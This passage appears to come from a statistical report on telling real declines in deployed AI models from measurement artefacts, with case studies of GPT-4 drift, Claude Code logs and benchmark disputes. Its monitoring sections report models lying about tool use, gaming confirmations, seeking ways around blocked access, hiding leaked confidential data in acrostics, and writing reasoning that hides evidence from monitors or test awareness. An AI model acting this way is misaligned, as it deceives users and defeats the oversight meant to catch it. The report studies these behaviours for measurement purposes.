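Gao and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on how these differences relate to quality. They compared endpoints by their distance in model equality testing and by their accuracy on a coding benchmark. The distance explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps. Some pairs were far apart but equally accurate, often because both failed nearly every task in different ways. The harmless hardware and software changes in Kübler and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a detected difference need not mean lower quality. A positive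 probe is therefore a reason to measure quality, and reporting it as a decline would be a mistake.

Probes can also miss serious faults. Like any other test sent through the API, they would not have detected the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. A probe sent through Claude Code itself might have caught the length limit in the system prompt, because a new system prompt can alter the probabilities of the first token. It could have caught the lost reasoning history only if the tester had first left a session idle.

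Small probes can also miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a tester who sent one probe an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and one odd reply among a day's 24 would hardly change the average. Miao and colleagues' method estimates the share of requests that go to a substitute model, but in simulations with 250 requests, its typical error was about 6 percentage points when half the requests went to the substitute. The method is therefore better suited to large substitutions than to faults of this size.

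Some changes also do not affect the first token. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, and a different default temperature would not change the log probabilities. A provider could also recognise the probes and answer them with the old model, although Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to its reputation if caught would outweigh the benefit.

### Using probes alongside quality evaluations

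In a retrospective inquiry, a probe is most useful for dating the change. If the probe's reading shifts by three times its hourly noise (an assumed figure), Bai's formula gives a 95% interval of just over an hour either side of the estimated date, compared with nearly five weeks for the 4-point fall in the 12-week example. That fall would also have been statistically significant if a probe had pointed to week 6 before anyone looked at the scores, because the investigator would not have had to correct for searching across possible dates. This advantage disappears if the probe flags too many dates.

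If the evaluation scores fell but the probe results didn't change, a replacement of the whole model is unlikely. The investigator should look at parts of the system that the probe didn't pass through, at faults affecting a small share of requests, and at the evaluation itself. If the probe results changed but the scores didn't, the change may have been harmless, or it may have affected something the evaluation left out. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) found in exploratory tests of several model versions that checks aimed at specific risks can reveal declines that overall scores miss. The investigator should therefore test the functions that matter most to users before concluding that nothing got worse.

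Unchanged probe results also have some value when nobody has rerun the evaluation. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the system in a compliance document may not be the one users are getting. If hourly probes on the same route have shown no change for a year, it is more reasonable to rely on an old evaluation result, at least for the model itself.

These methods all require replies collected before the suspected change. Investigators who didn't keep a probe record may still have saved answers from old evaluations. If the prompts, settings and route were the same each time, they can apply model equality testing to those answers to look for a change that the pass rates were too coarse to show. For an open-weight model, they can also run the published weights and compare them with what the provider serves now, which can show that the two differ but not when the difference began.

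## Separating model changes from measurement changes

A score can change because of the test rather than the model. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered two scores in the model's system card, the document that describes a model and its test results. Both were for BrowseComp, a test of web research, where an improved check had found more answers that Claude had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked three single-agent answers as wrong, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent version, it blocked the leaked solutions and reran the 11 affected problems. Claude solved eight of them again, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The two editions of the card therefore report different scores for the same model.

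### Seven sources of false change

| What changed | How it can move the result | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The new set is harder, or mixes types of question differently | Compare only the tasks in both runs, and report each type separately |
| Prompts | New wording brings out different behaviour | Run the old and new prompts on the same model version |
| Answer parsing | The program that extracts answers misses a correct one in an unexpected format | Rescore the archived outputs of both periods with one parser |
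| Grader | The grader becomes stricter or more lenient | Rescore the archived outputs of both periods with one frozen grader |
| Test software | A new version changes the tools, time limits or routing | Rerun the old version of the test on today's model |
| Visible logs | The provider stops showing part of what the system does | Use measures that the logs record in the same way throughout |
| Choice of sessions | Users take on different work, or old logs are missing | Compare sessions of the same kind, or reweight them to a fixed mix |

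Rescoring is the easiest of these checks because it doesn't require the old model. Suppose the March outputs scored 58% under the March grader and the June outputs scored 54% under the June grader. If the March outputs score only 55% under the June grader, the change in grader accounts for three of the four points. This works only if the tester kept the full outputs, not just a list of passes and failures.

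If the grader is a language model behind an API, it can also change without notice. To detect this, the tester can include the same few hundred archived answers in every grading run. Those answers never change, so any lasting shift in their scores comes from the grader. Similarly, a monitor that becomes more sensitive to the same conduct distorts a monitoring series.

Test software can change very often. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of Claude Code on 17 and 18 April 2026, and the first changed how the program starts. Such a release is a measurement change for testers who use Claude Code only as a harness for testing a model, and they can check its effect by reinstalling the earlier version and rerunning the test. The release is a change to the system under test if the question is whether Claude Code itself got worse.

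The software can also send a question to the wrong model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when Anthropic's classifiers flagged a prompt, Claude Code automatically had Claude Opus 4.8 answer it instead of Fable 5. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had scored.

### A prime-number test that contained only primes

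The best-known dispute over a measured decline began in July 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI still offered both versions of each model through its API. The dispute was about whether the June version of GPT-4 was worse, not whether the versions differed.

In the first version of the study, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called a complete reversal in apparent accuracy.

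Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and concluded that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. On their reading, all four models were equally bad at the task.

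Chen and his colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on the full set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The revised paper also reports how often each version gave each answer, so a reader can work out how each version would have scored on other test sets.

| Numbers in the test | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 points |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% | +29.4 points |
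| Both together | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 points |
| A random draw from 1,000 to 20,000 (calculated) | 73.4% | 89.1% | +15.7 points |

Overall accuracy is a weighted average, R = Σ wₖrₖ, where rₖ is the accuracy on questions of type *k* and wₖ is their share of the test. Only about 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so the June version would have looked better on a random sample of them.

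Even the 33-point fall depends on the choice of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from that range, where about two thirds of all composites end in an even digit or a 5. The March version could recognise those numbers from the last digit, and its 70.4% is close to what this method alone would give. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every composite with a factor below 30, so the last digit could not identify any composite in their set. They also noticed that the March version listed the possible factors and then declared the number prime without dividing. In one example in the revised paper, the model did attempt a division, but it wrongly found a remainder when dividing 4,323 by 3.

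### What the new prompt comparisons showed

The drop in accuracy depended on how it was measured, but the model's behaviour did change. The average reply to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version answered without writing out any steps. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change in behaviour.

To measure the effect, the revised study put the same questions with and without the instruction to think step by step. It also included another arithmetic task, which was to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1.)

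| Task and prompt | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, plain question | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Primes, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, plain question | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Happy numbers, step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

On the plain happy-number question, the June version scored slightly higher, but with 500 questions the difference could be due to chance. With the step-by-step instruction, it scored 48 points lower. A tester who used only one of the two prompts would have reported either no clear change or a large drop, depending on which one they used.

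The objection to the prime test also doesn't apply to the happy-number result, because the answers were counts and no single guess was right every time. The result shows that the instruction had nearly stopped working on this task, but not that the June version had lost the ability to work through the steps. A differently worded prompt might have brought that behavior back. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly held that slightly different prompts were needed to draw out the same capability. Either way, someone whose product relied on the old prompt would have seen it perform worse.

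### Correct code in the wrong wrapping

The study also gave the models 50 easy programming problems and sent each reply straight to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study counted replies as failures because of their formatting. The June version put its code between rows of backquotes, which display neatly in a chat window but are not valid Python.

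Chen and his colleagues then removed the extra text and rescored the replies.

| Version | Raw reply passes | Passes after removing extra text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

After rescoring, the 42-point decline became an 18-point rise, which on 50 problems is only 1.9 standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent. GPT-4's June replies were still faulty, because the prompt had asked for the code only, and a program that fed them directly into other software would have stopped working.

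Parsing can also produce a false improvement. In a test of questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example from the paper, the March version found the right answer, but the software around it couldn't read the format and returned an error. This test wasn't rescored, so it is unclear how much of the rise was genuine.

The revised paper argues that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, but part of the new evidence has the same weakness as the old. When the researchers asked for "yes or no in squared brackets", compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but consistently capitalized "Yes". A parser that ignored capitalization would probably have removed most of the drop.

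Other results are harder to attribute to parsing. GPT-4 followed an instruction not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" on 74% of sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. The share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 97.6% to about 22%. To measure chance variation, the researchers also gave the survey to each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Between runs of the same version, 2.8% or 7.0% of answers differed, depending on the version, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

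### Laurenzo's 6,852 Claude Code sessions

In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code had become unreliable for complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* explains how readers connected her to the GitHub account. Ben Vanik, who worked with her on the analysis, also posted its text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Vanik had Claude write the report from his data, which covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

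The report links the decline to a setting sent with each request, a header named redact-thinking-2026-02-12. The session logs showed all reasoning until 4 March. On 8 March 58% of it was hidden, and from 12 March all of it was hidden.

Boris Cherny (bcherny) of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied that the header hid reasoning from display without reducing it, and that anyone analysing stored transcripts would find no reasoning there once the header was on. But he also named two changes that could have shortened the reasoning itself: the lower default effort of early March, and adaptive thinking, a mode in use since 9 February that lets Opus 4.6 decide how long to think.

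If Cherny is right, the share of visible reasoning is no evidence of how much Claude reasoned. But each block of reasoning also has a signature, a string that stayed in the logs when the text disappeared. In 7,146 blocks that still had both, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.971, so Laurenzo and Vanik also used signatures to estimate the length of hidden reasoning.

| Period | Estimated median length of a reasoning block |
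|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | about 2,200 characters |
| Late February | about 720 |
| 1 to 5 March | about 560 |
| From 12 March, all text hidden | about 600 |

The header can't explain most of the fall, which happened while the text was still visible. The later estimate assumes that the relationship between signatures and reasoning stayed the same after the header, which nobody outside Anthropic could check. If that assumption holds, the estimate supports Cherny, because the length hardly changed when the text disappeared. A shorter median block also doesn't necessarily mean less reasoning in total, since Claude might have divided the same amount into more blocks.

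### Measures that did not depend on visible reasoning

The logs recorded tool calls the same way throughout, so Cherny's objection doesn't apply to counts based on them, though those counts have other problems.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March | Could hiding the reasoning explain it? | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 | No | The type of work may have changed |
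| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% | No | The early figure rests on about 1,160 edits, the later one on about 14,900 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 | Not directly | Users who distrust a system interrupt it more |
| Uses of "simplest" by Claude per 1,000 tool calls | 2.7 | 4.7 | No | Some uses are harmless |
| Stop-hook alarms | 0 before 8 March | 173 by 25 March | No | Vanik wrote the hook because of the problem |

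The stop hook is a script that searches Claude's messages for phrases such as "good stopping point" and makes Claude continue working when it finds one. TechRadar repeated the claim that the script's alarms rose from zero to about ten a day, but the zero comes from the period before the script existed. The proper check is to run the same list of phrases over the old transcripts. That check would still be biased towards finding a decline, because Vanik added each phrase after Claude had used it in a bad session. It would be fairer to draw the phrases from half of the later sessions and compare the other half with the old transcripts.

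Some of the most striking numbers are based on very little data. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) reports a 642% increase in Claude's use of "simplest", but that figure describes the words in the user's prompts. The published word counts imply about 4 uses before 8 March and 19 after. The same review repeats that, after the change, reasoning length varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day, compared with 2.6-fold before. The hour with the longest reasoning contained only 13 blocks. Without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the later ratio is also about 2.6.

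The fall in files read per edit is better evidence, and its timing helps narrow down the cause. In successive weeks from 26 January, the ratio was 21.8, 6.3, 5.2, 2.8, 3.2, 2.5, 2.2, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.6. Most of the fall happened before the header arrived, so it matches the header much less closely than Laurenzo and Vanik claim. The drop from 5.2 to 2.8 fits adaptive thinking better. But the largest drop, from 21.8 to 6.3, happened in the period they use as their example of good performance, so something other than a declining model can evidently change this ratio a great deal.

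The user's work changed between February and March. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. By early March the user was running five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. In March, 26% of requests came from subagents, helper sessions that Claude starts itself. If a subagent reads a file and the main session edits it, a count kept separately for each session would record an edit without a read. The report doesn't explain how it treats this case.

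A shift in the type of work can lower the ratio even if Claude behaves exactly as before. The total change splits into two parts:

R(after) − R(before) = Σ w(before) × [r(after) − r(before)] + Σ [w(after) − w(before)] × r(after)

Here *r* is the number of reads per edit in one type of work and *w* is that type's share of all edits. The first sum is the change within each type, and the second is the change in the mix. Suppose Claude always reads eight files per edit in old code and one in code it has just written. If the share of edits in old code drops from 80% to 14%, the ratio drops from 6.6 to 2.0, which is the whole reported fall, even though the first sum is zero. A shift that large is unlikely, but only a breakdown by project and type of task could show how much of the fall is not due to the mix.

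Missing logs make that breakdown harder. Vanik writes that Claude deleted his January logs, and "noxa", the report's author, explained in the thread with Cherny that Claude Code discards old logs by default. Opus 4.6 also came out during the early period, so some sessions from that period may have used an older model. Comparing only sessions that used the same model version would remove that doubt.

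A replay would be stronger evidence than any reanalysis of the logs. Laurenzo's team could restore its code to an old state and have Claude Code repeat the same tasks several times, both with the default settings and with adaptive thinking off and effort set to high. That would measure the effect of the settings, though it couldn't reproduce the January system. In the thread, noxa said that the poor results had persisted with those settings changed, and another user, Majromax, asked for a comparison of the same prompts through a subscription and through the API. The report doesn't include a comparison of the settings or of the two types of access.

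Cherny later examined sessions that another user had submitted, all with effort already set to high. Agent Hypervisor quotes his conclusion that Claude made things up on turns with no reasoning and was correct on turns with deep reasoning. This comparison holds the user and the project constant and points to a fault in adaptive thinking. But it covers only five sessions, which the user picked because they went badly, so it can't show how common the fault was or whether it had become more common. The three product changes that Anthropic identified later that month all began on or after 4 March, so they can't account for the fall in February.

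### Six tasks against thirty

On 12 April 2026, bratao (2026) posted *Claude Opus 4.6 accuracy on BridgeBench hallucination test drops* to Hacker News, sharing a claim by BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench benchmark, that Opus 4.6 was "nerfed", meaning deliberately weakened. In a post quoted by BeInCrypto, BridgeMind reported that the model's accuracy on its hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% within a week, and that the model had dropped from second place to tenth.

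The computer scientist Paul Calcraft replied that the earlier score came from six tasks and the new one from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, he put the scores at 87.6% in the earlier run and 85.4% in the new one. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* gives the same task counts. Calcraft's 87.6% doesn't match the earlier run's overall score of 83.3%, although both should cover the same six tasks. He may have used a different measure or weighting.

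If every task counts equally and his figures use the same scale as the new score, the 24 added tasks averaged about 64%. The formula for reads per edit also works here, with accuracy on each task in place of *r*. The change on the six shared tasks lowers the score by 2.2 points, and adding the other 24 lowers it by 17.1, which is more than the 15 points in BridgeMind's announcement.

Opus 4.6 had no earlier results on those 24 tasks, so a low score on them is equally consistent with a decline and with the model having always done poorly on them. Running the 30 tasks a hundred more times would measure today's accuracy more precisely, but it could not supply the missing results from the week before.

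Scores on two different task sets can be compared if both sets are random draws from the same large pool, but six tasks would be too few even then. Assuming a standard deviation of 30 points between tasks, the difference between the mean scores on a set of six and a set of 30 has a standard error of 13.4 points, so a 15-point gap could easily arise by chance.

The results on the shared tasks don't prove that nothing changed, either. If the change in score varies by 10 points from task to task (also an assumption), the average over six tasks is compatible with anything from a 10-point fall to a 6-point rise. Reubend, a user in bratao's thread, noted that the BridgeBench site didn't list the number of runs and suspected that each score came from a single run.

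BridgeMind could have estimated the difficulty of the new tasks by running an open-weight model on both sets. Since it would control that model's weights and software, a similar gap between the model's scores on the two sets would suggest that the tasks caused the difference. The estimate would be rough, because tasks that are harder for one model aren't always harder for another. BridgeMind could have avoided most of the problem by keeping the original six tasks in every later run and reporting their score separately.

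## Reading monitoring rates when the base rate moves

A misconduct monitor is usually a language model that reads an AI agent's sessions and flags those in which the agent seems to have done something it shouldn't, such as deleting files without permission. The share of sessions it flags can shift when the agent, the users or the monitor changes, but it can also stay the same despite such a change.

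### What a flagged rate consists of

Let *m* be the base rate of misconduct, *s* the monitor's sensitivity (the share of misconduct it flags) and *q* its false-positive rate (the share of harmless sessions it flags). The flagged rate is then

F = ms + (1 − m)q

Suppose misconduct doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% of sessions while the monitor's sensitivity halves from 80% to 40% and its false-positive rate stays at 0.5%.

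| Per million sessions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with misconduct | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Misconduct flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Misconduct missed | 200 | 1,200 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 4,995 | 4,990 |
| All flagged sessions | 5,795 (0.58%) | 5,790 (0.58%) |

The missed cases have risen sixfold, but the flagged rate has hardly moved. Human review of every flagged session wouldn't reveal the change, because reviewers would confirm 800 cases both times. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged sessions would reveal it, since the share with misconduct has risen from 0.02% to 0.12%, but this would take about 11,000 sessions from each period for 80% power. Planting sessions with known misconduct among the real ones takes much less work. About 20 in each period would usually be enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 40%, provided the planted misconduct is as hard to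 spot as the real kind.

With good estimates of *s* and *q*, an investigator can solve the equation for the base rate:

m = (F − q)/(s − q)

The result is very sensitive to *q*, because 86% of the flags in the example are false positives. If the false-positive rate before the change were actually 0.55% instead of 0.5%, the same flagged rate would imply misconduct in 0.04% of sessions, not 0.1%.

### Some models are harder to monitor

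Sensitivity depends on the model being watched, so a new release can change *m* and *s* on the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol were each given the conversation up to the last turn and produced that turn. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at severity 3 or higher, which covers actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

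Chance is a poor explanation for this gap. If the monitor flagged no task for both models, chance would split 107 flags at least this unevenly only about 0.02% of the time, and any overlap would make chance an even worse explanation. But the monitor judged misconduct from each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and between actions, and OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less.

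That finding comes from tests that OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). One model performs a task, and a second model reads the record and answers a question about what the first one did. Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because it wrote shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence. It also scored lower at most lengths when the second model could see its actions. When told to control how it wrote its reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

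If we ignore false positives, lower sensitivity could explain the whole gap only if the monitor's sensitivity to Astra's misconduct were 47% of its sensitivity to Sol's, for example 37% instead of 80%. We can't tell from OpenAI's monitorability score whether sensitivity fell that far, because the score combines the rates for misconduct and harmless behaviour, and it comes from different tasks. Other evidence suggests that Astra did behave better. In tests where a warning or an access error blocked the way, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs at maximum effort and Astra in 19%. The fall in flags therefore probably reflects some real improvement, but the 53% reduction doesn't measure how much less Astra misbehaves.

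A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, considers the possibility that Astra recognised the tests at least as often as Sol but kept this out of its written reasoning. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks and Sol in 2.8%, whereas the rate in the original sessions was 0.76%. When the tasks in which either model mentioned being tested were excluded, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because tasks in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it would remain in the comparison.

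Sensitivity can also rise without the model behaving any better. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol and Astra leaked the same confidential figures, but Sol hid them in acrostics and image data, while Astra put them in conspicuous encoded comments. A monitor that saw only actions therefore caught Astra more often.

Totals from different system cards are not comparable either. OpenAI increased the number of misconduct categories it tracks from six to 11. Flags fell overall but rose in one category, searching for credentials.

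### When the work changes and the agent does not

A change in the mix of work can change the flagged rate, just as it can change the number of files read per edit. Suppose coding grows from 40% to 60% of an agent's traffic, while the monitor flags 1% of coding sessions and 0.2% of other sessions throughout. The overall flagged rate rises from 0.52% to 0.68%. With 100,000 sessions in each period, that difference is 4.6 standard errors, so it would be statistically significant even though the agent behaves as before.

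Fixed weights remove the effect. The investigator chooses one mix of work, w*ₖ, and applies it to the flagged rates fₖ(t) of every period:

F*(t) = Σ w*ₖ fₖ(t)

With weights of 40% for coding and 60% for the rest, F* is 0.52% in both periods. This simple method fails in several situations.

The mix of sessions can change within a category. A monitor might flag 0.5% of short coding sessions and 2% of long ones, perhaps because a long session gives the agent more chances to do something wrong. If long sessions then grow from a third of coding to two thirds, the coding rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, and F* rises to 0.72% with no change in behaviour. Splitting coding by session length would solve this, as would counting flags per tool call if each call carries the same risk. But finer categories contain fewer sessions, so chance affects their rates more. If the non-coding work, with its fixed weight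 of 60%, shrank to 500 sessions, a flagged rate of 0.2% would mean a single flag. With coding still at 1%, a second flag by chance would raise F* from 0.52% to 0.64%. A category that didn't exist in the earlier period has no earlier rate to compare with.

The choice of weights can determine whether the overall flagged rate rises or falls. Suppose the rate falls from 1% to 0.8% in coding and rises from 0.2% to 0.4% elsewhere. With the same weights before and after, the overall rate falls if coding has more than half the weight and rises if it has less.

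| Fixed weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40% coding, 60% other | 0.52% | 0.56% |
| 60% coding, 40% other | 0.68% | 0.64% |

Both rows are correct, so an accurate report would say that the agent got better at one kind of work and worse at another. Fixed weights also don't correct for a change in the monitor's sensitivity.

Investigators who don't know which categories to use can look for a change in the requests themselves. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares new texts or images with a sample from before the change. Like the audit by Richter and colleagues, it works by betting, but it needs only one stream of data. It repeatedly updates a hypothesis about what has changed, and in one version a language model proposes the hypotheses in words. In tests, as few as 30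 earlier items were enough to control false alarms. If the detector finds a shift in users' prompts, the investigator has reason to suspect that a change in the mix of requests moved the monitoring rate, and may also have a description of what is new.

### How much traffic moved real rates

The best public evidence on the size of these effects comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They measured how often each model misbehaved in real use. They also replayed old conversations with a newer model, as OpenAI later did for Astra. A replay keeps the requests the same, so it needs no categories or weights.

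| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 lied about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2 did. Nearly all of the rise appeared when old conversations were replayed, so it can be explained without new kinds of requests. The replay was misleading for calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses the browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. It suggested that this would become rarer, but it became three times as common. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay environment and the real ChatGPT, rather than to changes in the conversations.

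They also replayed conversations from both periods with GPT-5.4 in the same environment. Changing only the period the conversations came from changed each behaviour's rate by a factor of at most about 2.5. That is still large, since nine of the 20 behaviours they tracked changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The effect may not come only from users, because the old conversations also contain the older model's replies.

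Rates varied a good deal even while the same model was deployed. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more within one deployment than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. System prompt updates and other adjustments account for an unknown part of the variation within deployments. A rise in flags just after a release is therefore weak evidence against the new model unless it is larger than the usual week-to-week variation.

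Only the developer can replay recent private conversations, but outsiders can use public ones. With WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to detect a tenfold increase but not a 50% one.

### Rare events

Serious misconduct is rare enough that investigators often have only a handful of cases to compare. Suppose a monitor finds 4 cases in one quarter and 12 in the next, with the same number of sessions in each. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, each of the 16 cases would be equally likely to fall in either quarter. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 and 12, in either direction, is

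2 × P(4 or fewer heads in 16 tosses) = 2 × 2,517/65,536 ≈ 0.08

The threefold increase in cases isn't significant at the 5% level. The data are compatible with a second-quarter rate anywhere from slightly below the first quarter's to almost 13 times as high. Even if the true rate had tripled, a comparison with 16 cases in total would reach significance only about 40% of the time.

The two periods may differ in exposure, meaning the amount of use in which a case could have occurred and been found. If the rate is unchanged, each case falls in the later period with probability E₁/(E₀ + E₁), where E₀ and E₁ are the exposures in the earlier and later periods. If exposure had doubled, that probability would be two thirds, and 12 or more of the 16 cases would fall in the second quarter about a third of the time, so the counts would be no reason to suspect a change.

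This test assumes that cases occur independently. If one badly configured test environment produced nine of the 12 later cases, the effective sample size is much smaller than the number of cases, and counting environments would be better than counting sessions.

The true rate can also be above zero when a monitor finds no cases. Neither Astra nor Sol received a flag of severity 4, the highest level, in OpenAI's 54,218 simulated tasks. The usual 95% upper limit after zero cases in n tasks is 3/n, which puts the rate of such flags below about one in 18,000 tasks. The limit for the misconduct itself is higher if the monitor misses some of it. Williams and colleagues calculated a similar limit for kinds of misconduct that nobody had listed in advance. With about 700,000 sampled replies, they could be confident of seeing a new kind at least ten times only if it occurred in at least about 3 of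 every 100,000 replies.

### Incident totals

The number of incidents a company records depends on much more than the model. If a monitor checks a share *c* of *N* sessions, the expected number of true cases it finds is

N × c × m × s

Only *m* describes how often the model misbehaves. If use grows by half and the monitored share rises from 5% to 25%, the total rises to 7.5 times its earlier value with no change in *m*.

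Monitoring coverage varies widely. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic checks all outputs with extended thinking from common agent harnesses inside the company, 5% of another group of outputs that show signs of tool use, and 25% of potentially harmful tool calls from common coding agents. Ten flags at 5% coverage suggest about 200 in the full traffic, while ten flags at 25% suggest about 40. If staff moved their work from a harness with 5% coverage to one with full coverage, the number of flags would rise about 20-fold. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, so its totals from before and after September 2026 are not comparable without adjustment.

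A count of zero incidents may mean that monitoring was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled both the filter's blocking and its logging for these chats. The log would have shown no dangerous requests, whatever the contractors had asked. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan what people had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams, so even the later count largely reflects who was using the system.

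A more thorough search also finds more incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search for cases in which models had reached the open internet. The search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, about 2% of the total. A period searched this way will show more incidents than one in which the company relied on users and staff to report them. Each incident still proves that the model can act in this way, but to show that a model has become less reliable, an investigator needs the number of incidents per unit of comparable use, found with the same effort and by the same definition.

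### How likely a change was beforehand

Changes in the system have a base rate too. Let *h* be the probability, before anyone looks at the data, that the system changed in a given week. If a test has power *w* and a false-alarm rate α, the probability that an alarm is real is

P(change | alarm) = hw/(hw + (1 − h)α)

| Week (assumed values) | Prior probability | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
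| Quiet week | 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Release week | 20% | 80% | 5% |

Both rows use a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a change by 16 in each. In a quiet week, that is not enough to make a change more likely than not. The power would have to be more than 99 times the false-alarm rate, which at 80% power means a false-alarm rate below 0.8%.

Over a year with 48 quiet weeks and four release weeks, the tester should expect about 2.8 alarms in quiet weeks, 0.4 of them real, and 0.8 in release weeks, 0.64 of them real. If the tester investigates every alarm equally, most of that work will go to false alarms.

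In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) recommends using a time-varying hazard rate, a probability of change that varies over time, to decide when to retrain forecasting models. He raises the probability around product launches, price changes and other known interventions, and requires stronger evidence at quiet times. He also derives a threshold from costs, under which retraining is worthwhile if the probability of a change exceeds the cost of retraining divided by the cost of keeping the old model after a change. By the same reasoning, a 14% probability justifies rerunning an evaluation if the rerun costs a tenth as much as an unnoticed decline, but it would not justify telling customers that the model has got worse.

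The hazard rate also affects the estimated date of a change. In the 12-week example, the end of week 7 had 25% of the probability when every date was equally likely beforehand. If the provider had published a release then, and the investigator considered that date 20 times as likely as any other beforehand, its probability would rise to 87%. The end of week 9 fits the scores badly, so the same weighting for a release on that date would raise its probability only from 2% to 29%. A release note can be enough to favor one date over others that fit the scores about equally well, but the scores can still outweigh it.

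### Where the prior comes from

The most direct source for a prior is a release log combined with earlier measurements. Williams and colleagues found that 11 of the 20 behaviours they tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When one named model replaces another, a prior of about 50% that any one behaviour has changed this much is therefore reasonable. Part of that figure reflects changes in use, and for the rarest behaviours part of it is chance. It is also weak evidence about small updates under an unchanged name. For those, Chauvin and colleagues counted 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, which implies a rate of about 1.7% per endpoint per week, but most of these endpoints served open-weight models, and a change in token probabilities need not affect quality.

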